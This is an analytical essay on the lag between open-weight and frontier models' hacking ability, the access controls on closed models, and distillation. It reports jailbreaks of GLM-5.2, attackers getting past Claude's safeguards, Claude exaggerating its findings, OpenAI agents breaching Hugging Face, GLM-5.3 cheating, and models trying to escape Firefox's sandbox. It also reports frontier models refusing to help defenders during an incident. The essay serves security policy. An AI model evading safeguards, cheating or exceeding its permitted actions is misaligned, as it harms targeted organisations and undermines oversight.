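Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested models on a common flaw in web applications that lets a user see other people's records by changing an identifier in a request. The F1 score combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Given only a prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent and Anthropic's Claude Code 32 percent. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 for each flaw it found. Software that Semgrep sells to guide models through the search scored 53 to 61 percent. Semgrep did not test this software with GLM-5.2 alone, so the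 comparison doesn't show exactly how much the tooling would add to an open-weight model. Still, the software's lead over GLM-5.2 was at least twice GLM-5.2's lead over Claude Code.

Free tools can also work well. A post on the blog of APNIC (2026), which manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes a researcher's own open-source framework for finding flaws. The researcher used it with closed Claude models and the open-weight GLM-5.1 to find zero-days in widely used software, and credits the framework more than the models. Having built the framework, the researcher has a reason to favour it, but the zero-days were real either way.

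An attacker can also use several models together. Dualuse tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 on ten simulated break-ins to web applications and found that they approached the targets differently. Together they matched the closed Opus 4.7. The pair had twice as many tokens as either model alone, but an attacker can afford that at these prices. In the formula for the assumed minimum, O(t) should therefore stand for the best combination of open-weight models, which may be better than any single one.

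Saebo and colleagues measured how much a head start helps. They asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro to write exploits, first from a description of the flaw and then with a working proof of concept as well. They graded each proof of concept by how much of the work it left to do. The table covers the two most dangerous grades:

| What the proof of concept already gives | Model | Exploits without it | Exploits with it |
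|---|---|---|---|
| Strong control over the program | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Strong control over the program | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| The attack itself, or nearly | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| The attack itself, or nearly | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

Security researchers often publish proofs of concept for known flaws, and a skilled attacker can write one. Tests that give the model only a description of the flaw will underestimate what such an attacker can do with the model.

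Further training could improve a model more than tooling does, but it is harder. In 2025, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as good at hacking as possible, and it was still worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. That suggested that a weak starting model limits what later training can add. Starting models are much stronger now, and Iozzo's comparison of GLM-5 with GLM-5.1 suggests that further training can still add a lot.

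Few attackers could do such training themselves. Teaching a large model new skills takes more memory than running it, and also requires thousands of practice targets and an automatic way to check whether each attack worked. A state could do this, but most criminal groups would find it easier to improve the harness or wait two or three months for the next release. They could also use a model that somebody else has trained and shared, as people already do with versions that no longer refuse requests.

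### What criminals are known to do with open models

There is good evidence that hackers are interested in bypassing safeguards. In June, about a week after GLM-5.2 came out, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak the model for hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* describes screenshots from these forums in which some users got GLM-5.2 to explain how to get around its own limits, and others only had to claim that they were protecting a company.

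Many criminals already buy malicious chatbots, jailbreaks and stolen AI account keys from one another. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware groups at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that criminals could now use GLM-5.2 to build their own tools for phishing emails and fraud scripts. Those tasks are far easier than the exploits and network attacks that AISI and CAISI test.

But Bass was describing what criminals could do, and forum posts are not evidence of actual break-ins. Baker added that many of the AI-written exploits and malware researchers had found in real attacks were not very good. He said that criminals' skill at using AI had, overall, not caught up with their wish to use it.

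In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects more from private models. He argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a model that helps with many tasks could change it deeply. He imagines one person managing a team of AI agents that break into networks, stay there and spread. As evidence that attackers can work this way, he cites two campaigns that Anthropic documented. Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing because they used Claude in both campaigns.

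Nobody can monitor private copies in the same way. An exploit doesn't show which model helped write it, and developers receive no reports from models running on rented servers. Published cases will therefore involve closed models more often, even if criminals use open-weight ones just as much. Heavy use should still leave some traces. Police seize servers, gangs leak each other's messages, and careless hackers leave their files where investigators can find them, as the user of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in OALABS Research's investigation did. The lack of well-documented cases is therefore weak evidence that serious use of open-weight models is still uncommon.

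Other signs are hard to interpret. The 6,500 stripped models on Hugging Face show that such models are easy to get, but they have lawful uses, and nobody knows how many of their users are criminals. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws that Lambert sees as the moment when AI's security risks began to materialise. Both defenders and attackers find such flaws, and the number of disclosures doesn't show which models anyone used.

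In one clear case, a defender used open-weight models during a real intrusion. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Saebo and colleagues report that frontier models refused to help Hugging Face with critical parts of its response, so it switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. One of these was GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face had the staff and machines to use the model during a live incident, and a professional criminal group could do the same.

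It is harder to say what amateurs could do. GLM-5.2 completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, so its user would have had to take over when it got stuck. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Irregular was reporting some successes in such attacks for GLM-5.3 by October, although the model also broke instructions in a separate test. As models finish more of the work alone, their users need less skill. But the experts who run these tests choose the target, set up the tools and notice when something is wrong. Their results are therefore a fair guide to what a criminal syndicate could do with the same model, but probably overstate what someone in RAND's lowest tier could do.

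## What access controls on closed models achieve

Access controls on closed models do not lower the minimum hacking capability to assume of attackers, because running an open-weight model requires no account. The controls do matter above that minimum, since an attacker who gets past them has a frontier model's help months before an open-weight model offers the same.

Let C(t) be the best hacking help that a particular attacker can get from closed models on date t despite the controls. If the attacker has no private or stolen model, the best help available is

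A(t) = max(O(t), C(t))

If the controls fail completely, C(t) equals the frontier, F(t). If they work perfectly, the attacker has only the best open-weight model, O(t), which trails the frontier by L months. Controls can therefore delay an attacker's access to a new level of ability by up to L months, but they cannot take away anything attackers can already download.

Suppose a closed model offers a new level of hacking help that 100 capable groups want, and an open-weight model will match it in five months. Without controls, the groups would have 500 group-months of use before then. Controls that kept out 90 of the groups would remove 450 of those. A company that ten of the groups attack would benefit less, because if each group has a 10 percent chance of getting past the controls, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Controls can therefore prevent many attacks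 across the economy and still be too unreliable for one heavily targeted company to depend on.

### Who may use the strongest hacking models

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. Anthropic named partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more, which had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

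Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the public version, Fable 5, was released on June 9 with protections that block some high-risk hacking requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and only vetted organisations can use it under the Mythos name. Anyone who defeated the public version's safeguards would therefore have a frontier model's help with hacking.

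In October Anthropic merged Glasswing and an older scheme for security professionals into one programme with three tiers (*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편*, 2026). OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak in August.

| Tier | Who can join | What members can do | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
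| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Respond to incidents, analyse malware, check whether flaws are real | Identity check, multifactor login |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Run authorised break-in tests, develop exploits | Evidence of real testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Run authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government |
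| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Find flaws, review code and respond to incidents with general-purpose models | Identity check, continuous monitoring, hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved defenders | Research flaws and test exploits with models trained for hacking | As for Blue, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Everyone outside these tiers faces much stricter limits. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on its general models block most hacking-related work. By contrast, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for Daybreak Red, answered 95 percent of requests for advanced security work in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI is more careful with its newest models. It keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue members and relaxes them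 only for Red members. It also released GPT-6 Cyber at first to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

Some conditions tie an account to a known person or company. An individual applying to Anthropic needs government-issued photo identification, and a testing firm needs proof such as an accreditation or a published record of flaws it has found. Other conditions make the account harder to steal. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires members to replace API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it bans long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for Daybreak accounts on September 1, according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*.

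Anthropic also stores Mythos users' requests and the model's answers for 30 days by default, though some customers are exempt. It forbids extortion, attacks that knock services offline, and any request with a stated malicious purpose in every tier.

A developer can also give defenders a model's results without letting them instruct the model. In August Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code for flaws and suggests patches. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this is much less risky than direct access, because the user receives a patch or an alert and cannot ask for an exploit.

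### Preparation time for defenders

AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and Anthropic and OpenAI justify their programmes in much the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says the aim is to equip trusted defenders before attackers use AI for hacking on a large scale.

Mozilla's work on Firefox most clearly shows what defenders can do with that time. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the model with finding 271 of them, all fixed in Firefox 150. Of the rest, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111, about a third of those also with Mythos Preview. The model therefore found roughly 300 of the 423 bugs.

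Early access to the model only partly explains this result. After Anthropic sent it a first batch of flaws in February, Mozilla built a harness on top of its existing automated tests and ran it with Opus 4.6, which anyone could use. Mozilla was already fixing 60 to 70 security bugs a month in February and March, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla only had to swap the model. It also had the staff to act on the findings, and more than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. An organisation without such a pipeline would have got less from the same model in the same month.

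The number of bugs doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that ordinary use of the browser could trigger them, but it doesn't usually check whether each one is exploitable. It also usually takes more than one flaw to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection.

Firefox also remained open to attack, as GLM-5.3's exploits showed in September and October. They started from newly published fixes, and clearing a backlog of old flaws does not stop that kind of attack. Changes to the browser's design may protect it for longer. Mozilla had earlier locked some objects that researchers had used to escape the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines web content. Its logs recorded many failed attempts by AI models to escape that way.

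Other defenders found flaws faster than they could fix them. By June, Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was checking, disclosing and patching them. In October, when it launched a further programme for critical infrastructure and open-source software, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. The blogger jyn points out that patches can also be slow to reach critical systems, because operators often have to install them on site or in careful stages, and that patching Linux doesn't protect a power grid that runs on an old version of Windows.

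The preparation time also depends on when a defender gets access. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, on November 4:

| Defenders | Access to a Mythos model from | Months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners, about 50 | April 7 | 6.9 |
| Further Glasswing partners, about 150 | June 2 at the earliest | 5.1 at most |
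| Enterprise customers, through Claude Security | August 21 | 2.5 |
| Security teams in the October programme | October 6 at the earliest | 1 at most |

SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, so the first partners' seven-month head start was near the short end of that range. Claude Security's customers had a shorter head start on some tasks, because GLM-5.3, which has some of the same exploit-writing ability, came out a week after they got Mythos 5.

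Restricting a model thus delays most defenders as well as attackers. Each month that Anthropic spends vetting organisations shortens their preparation time, because the lag before open-weight models catch up runs from the closed model's first release. The US government can shorten that time too. In 2026 its export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic at first restored the model only for a set of US organisations. Organisations that join late can still get a more capable model than the open-weight ones. Security teams that joined in October, for example, could apply for Mythos 5.1, which is newer than the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched.

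### How well the controls have held

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations and steal information. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

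Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an exploit for it, then a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving its use.

Claude's trained refusals did not stop the group, but Anthropic's monitoring detected it. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its systems for detecting such attacks. If the group had run its own copy of an open-weight model, Anthropic could not have seen the campaign or warned anyone. The controls may not fully explain the small number of break-ins, because Claude also hampered the group by exaggerating its findings and reporting stolen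 passwords that did not work.

The hacker whom OALABS Research described in June 2026 met much less resistance while breaking into at least 14 companies. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, most of them late. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the models objected mainly when he asked how to make money from data he had already stolen. The logs do not confirm that he made any money from it.

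The hacker was using a stolen copy of Claude Code. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* traces it to a software developer whose server had been hacked in February. For a time, the developer and the hacker used the same installation. The hacker's files also contained other stolen installations. An identity check on an account like this would have led to the victim, but a ban would still have cut the hacker off until he found another account.

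The owner of a server the attacker had hacked noticed the intrusion and copied his files, including the complete logs of his sessions with the models. The researchers worked out from the logs who he probably was. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI exposed him. The agent software keeps these logs on the machine where it runs, and software for running an open-weight model may do the same. So although the case is good evidence that AI agents leave traces, it is weak evidence that access controls expose attackers.

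Project Glasswing limited access to chosen users, but this control also failed early. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that, according to press reports, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day the programme launched. Just Security reports that at least one group got in through one of Anthropic's vendors. Using a model through someone else's access is less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can end that access once it finds out. But while its access lasted, this group could use a frontier model without waiting for open-weight models to catch up.

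Adding organisations to an access programme increases the risk that one of them lets an outsider in. If each had a 1 percent chance of doing so, a programme with 50 members would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one leak, and one with 200 members about 87 percent. The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a programme that admits more defenders also needs stricter rules on logins, devices and keys to avoid letting in more attackers.

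Attackers were still getting substantial help from closed models a year after the Claude Code campaign. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a lone hacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take hundreds of millions of citizens' records, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican*. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes later campaigns against several victims each, by financially motivated criminals, a state spy and a political activist using stolen API keys.

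Published cases can't show what share of attackers the controls stop. Developers report only the campaigns they detect, and outside researchers see only those from which someone recovers files. Attackers who gave up after a refusal or went unnoticed are therefore mostly missing from published cases.

### Whether restriction is worth the trouble

Uren calls restriction unwinnable partly because of the OALABS case. He argues that a model cannot distinguish criminal hacking from authorised testing without information about the user's intent. This is a good argument against relying on refusals, but a weaker one against vetted access, where the developer gets some of that context by checking who the user is and whom they work for.

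The controls have also tightened since that case, in which the hacker used models from late 2025 that allowed most security work. By November 2026, most of the closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused every request for an exploit. A closed model today would probably refuse far more of the hacker's requests, unless they came from a vetted account.

Broader blocks hinder defenders. OALABS Research's analysts ran into several of Claude's policy blocks while building the software they used to study the hacker's logs, and one of the analysts argues against adding more. Hugging Face's staff had the same problem during the intrusion in July. Vetting can reduce the problem, but only for defenders who applied in time. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, while an attacker can download an open-weight model without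 applying.

Uren also thinks that the OALABS hacker could now do the same work with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine. If he is right, controls on closed models no longer protect companies like those 14. Controls hinder only attacks that need more capability than O(t).

For those attacks, delay and extra work for the attackers are useful even if temporary. In the same newsletter, Uren makes a similar case about police action against criminal services. Police took down the malware network Bumblebee in May 2024, and it was back by October. Two others returned, one within three months and the other within six. Uren still considers such operations useful because criminals have to spend time rebuilding their tools and come to trust one another less, and he compares the work to mowing a lawn. Banning accounts has a similar effect. The group behind the Claude Code campaign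 lost its accounts, its targets learned of the attack, and Anthropic published a description of how the attack worked.

However, access controls can hinder attackers only up to a point, because an attacker who finds a closed model too troublesome can switch to an open-weight one and lose only the difference between F(t) and O(t). Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, the hackers whose records Cisco's security researchers studied still mostly used closed models and easily got around the safeguards. The sample probably exaggerates this preference, because the researchers worked largely from records left behind by tools such as Claude Code and Codex. But it suggests that many attackers still found closed models worth the risk of a ban.

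Attackers' choice of model matters to defenders because developers can monitor only their own services. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* notes that cloud-based models leave prompt logs on the user's machine, and the developer may hold a second record on its servers. If stricter controls drive an attacker to a private open-weight model, the attacker has to work with capabilities some months behind, but the developer can no longer see the attack. In a campaign like the one run with Claude Code, the first warning would then have to come from the victim's own monitoring.

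## What keeps the gap short and what could widen it

A defender who plans around a lag of four to six months is relying on past measurements, and the lag has varied. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, have trailed American models in general ability by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In the autumn of 2026, American companies and the US government were trying to stop Chinese developers from copying answers from American models and renting American processors, both of which have helped them keep up.

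### Catching up with a tenth of the computing power

Developers of open-weight models have far less computing power than the frontier companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

New methods spread quickly, which helps poorer developers. Companies publish some of their research, staff change employers, and rivals know where to look once they hear that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, other companies had similar models within months, some trained with several times less computing power. But richer companies can copy good ideas too, and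 even a developer that understood a new method immediately might need about three months for a training run.

Better methods also make any given level of ability cheaper to reach each year, so a developer with less computing power gets there later. A simple model shows how much later:

L = 12 × log(r / s) / log(G)

L is the lag in months, and r is how many times more computing power the frontier company has. Shortcuts such as distillation reduce the computing the follower needs by a factor of s. G is the yearly growth in the frontier's effective computing power, which combines more processors with better methods. The model assumes that both sides use the same methods. If r and G are both ten, which is only an illustration for G, the lag depends on the shortcuts:

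| Saving from shortcuts | Lag |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| 3 times | 6.3 months |
| 5 times | 3.6 months |

Epoch AI tentatively thinks that distillation reduces the computing needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. In this model, a saving of that size shortens the lag from a year to close to the lags measured in 2026.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and made 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

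Distillation takes little computing because the stronger model has already worked out the answers. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models took only about 4 billion tokens. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97 percent, but 62 percent on a difficult science test where R1 scored 72 percent. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34 percent on the science test. To make a model reason well across many kinds of task, developers usually still need reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own trial and error.

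### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development work. They say the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, partly through "transfer stations", intermediaries that help customers get around regional restrictions and avoid being traced.

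The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and, according to UK AISI and CAISI, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16. If the agencies are right, a developer can use a new closed model's answers to improve its own model within 37 days.

At least one detail in the advisory conflicts with Anthropic's release dates. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025.

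SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by an American think tank, lists Anthropic's own published counts of exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed at least 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These figures come from an interested party and cover different periods. Even so, the amount of copying doesn't seem to determine how good the resulting model is, since Moonshot has produced stronger open-weight hacking models than MiniMax with about a quarter of the recorded exchanges.

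At a meeting in Chengdu in July, before the advisory came out, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique, and said they were open to acting against any that amounted to theft of intellectual property. China's commerce ministry said the same month that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). After the advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

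The two governments agree that distillation itself is legitimate but disagree about what these companies did. Sources also disagree about how much distillation helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, accepts that test scores alone cannot separate its effect from China's own progress.

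The most informative estimate comes from DeepSeek's researchers. In October they thought they were roughly three to six months behind the best American models and could fall nine months behind without any distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). In the simple model above, the extra three to six months means that distillation was cutting the computing DeepSeek needed by a factor of about two to three. The estimate is second-hand and not specific to hacking. If it is roughly right, distillation accounts for much of the catching up, but Chinese developers would still be less than a year behind without it.

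### Does distillation leave a hole in hacking skill?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a hypothesis about why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at writing exploits than at general work. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so training data collected from Claude would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but few exploits. Fable 5 also hands some risky requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which would have written some of the answers that got through.

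Kimi K3's results fit this explanation. It was about three months behind in general ability, but it never gained full control of the target on ExploitBench. The leading American models did so in about half the tasks. Irregular found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at skills such as recovering from failed approaches. These are general skills that it could have learned from ordinary programming sessions, which no filter would block.

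The results would look much the same if Moonshot had simply put little effort into training Kimi K3 to write exploits. AISI and CAISI tested what the model could do but didn't examine where it had learned to do it. They also estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so a weakness in exploit writing would lower its estimate more than that of a model tested on a wider range of tasks.

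Z.ai's models are evidence that distilled models can still be good at hacking. The US agencies accuse Z.ai of distillation too, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Two months later, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4 percent. Z.ai achieved this by training GLM-5.2 further in environments that rewarded it for finding security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's ability to build exploits grew more than Z.ai had intended.

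A developer can set up this kind of practice without answers from a closed model. So even if distillation leaves a model weaker at hacking, a determined developer can probably make up much of the difference in a few months. To test the hypothesis properly, someone would have to train two copies of the same model, one with distilled data and one without, and compare how far each fell behind in hacking and in other work.

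### Stopping distillation

The US agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they learn with one another and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

Defences against distillation seem to have begun to work. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because these safeguards had become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

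A complete cut-off would be much harder. Developers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to prevent than direct collection (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). They can distill open-weight models too. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

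Frontier companies could protect their strongest models by restricting access to them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They can also use those models to speed up their own research. Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow over the next few years, which could widen the gap even if nobody's share of the world's computing power changed.

### The chip rule of November 2026

American export controls had long prevented Chinese companies from importing the best Nvidia processors, but the companies could still rent them in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required them to get a licence to use large numbers of advanced American processors in overseas data centres. The News International reports that the threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100s.

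Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Its major releases have usually come about six months apart, but people familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects gaps of a year or more if it loses its overseas access entirely. It recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia processors in Indonesia. Faisal reports that its next major model, Kimi K4, may not arrive until mid-2027. The US chip curbs could also push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

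These reports rest on anonymous sources, and Moonshot may not lose all its access. Still, the dates can be used to work out a long delay. Suppose no open-weight model surpasses Kimi K3.1 Pro at hacking, while the frontier's time horizon keeps doubling every 4.7 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about level with Mythos 5, which came out on June 9, 2026:

| Date | Lag of the best open-weight model | Frontier's advantage in length of task |
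|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2026 | 4.9 months | 2.1 times |
| End of March 2027 | 9.7 months | 4.2 times |
| End of June 2027 | 12.7 months | 6.5 times |

A standstill that long is unlikely, because a developer can improve a model's hacking without training a new flagship. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score without a new base model. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, also built on an existing model. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with three or four times as many parameters. If Chinese developers stall, open-weight models from American developers could limit how far the lag grows, because those developers can keep using American processors. Amazon's Ergo, for example, was about six months behind the frontier in general ability.

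The rule affects how soon the next model arrives, but it will do little to stop attackers from running models that are already available. The largest of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, needs about 24 H200s, far fewer than the licensing threshold.

### Delaying or withholding the weights

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while vetted security partners helped evaluate the model's safety. On August 17, while the weights were still private, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape."

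A two-week delay gives defenders little time. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 7 percent in two weeks. The delay was only slightly longer than the 11 days Moonshot had planned between launching Kimi K3 and releasing its weights. Waiting lets a developer find a serious problem before an irreversible release, but it must last months to lengthen the lag substantially.

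A developer could instead stop publishing weights. By April 2026 Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases, and Meta, once a leading advocate of open-weight models, was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. Baidu had moved towards open releases after DeepSeek-R1's success. The lag depends on the best model that anyone still publishes, so one company's withdrawal would affect it only until another company caught up with the last model the first had released.

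No government appears to have banned or delayed the release of an open-weight model because of its hacking ability. The US government has used export controls to interrupt access to a closed model, Mythos 5. But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration supports open-weight models in general while opposing covert distillation. In July AISI suggested managing the risk from open-weight models by combining measures during training, testing and release.

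### The minimum can stall but cannot fall

None of these measures would take away help that attackers already have, because O(t) is the highest ability among all models whose weights anyone has published so far. That maximum can rise with new releases but never falls, even if Chinese developers have a bad year. In the table above, the frontier's advantage triples by the end of June 2027, but attackers still have Kimi K3.1 Pro throughout.

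A longer lag therefore delays only the attacks that need a more capable model than those already released. If Kimi K3.1 Pro can break into a company's network, the company is just as exposed even if the next open-weight model is a year late. Its exposure may even grow, because attackers can train the model further and improve the tools around it. The company can reduce its exposure by fixing its systems so that an attack requires more capability. An old model's training data will also cover less about new software, although its user can give it the documentation or source code.

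The lag can also shrink without giving attackers any more help. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what would happen if American companies deliberately slowed down. Open-weight models would then be fewer months behind only because the frontier was advancing more slowly. They distinguish what Chinese developers can do with their own talent, data and processors from what they get from American models and hardware. The more Chinese developers depend on American models, the more a slowdown at the frontier would slow them too.

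### When would open models match the April jump?

AISI had warned that past lags did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump in capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports AISI's view that they could do so "soon", but gives no date. Anthropic forecast that other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, but it was not referring specifically to open-weight models.

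Anyone who ignored AISI's warning and added four to seven months to Mythos Preview's April 7 launch would have expected an open-weight model to match it between early August and early November. In late August, GLM-5.3 could write similar exploits but still scored below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 6.9 months after Mythos Preview's launch, and the model performed about as well on AISI's simulated networks as Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5. The simple extrapolation was therefore correct for network attacks, though the release came only three days before the predicted period ended. This is a single case, and the network results don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro can write exploits as well as Mythos Preview.

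The next jump offers a clearer test. GPT-6 Astra, released by late October, has broken into AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has not. If no open-weight model can break into it by the end of May 2027, the lag for that kind of attack will have grown to more than seven months.

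## What the assumption changes in an AI developer's threat model

An AI developer that accepts this assumption has to work out what each attacker it already plans for gains from the best open-weight model. Lone professionals and criminal groups probably gain a lot, because the model can do work that they had no expert to do. The strongest states gain less, since they employ such experts and may also have private models. The developer should therefore expect the number of serious attempts to rise more than the skill of its strongest opponent.

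This conclusion comes from reasoning, because nobody appears to have published a count of attempted attacks on AI companies by tier. Tests of the models and several break-ins in 2026 provide evidence about parts of it.

### What each tier gains

Suppose a single scale measured skill at one kind of work, such as writing exploits. A team with skill S that runs an open-weight model of ability O can work at whichever level is higher:

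ability with the model = max(S, O)

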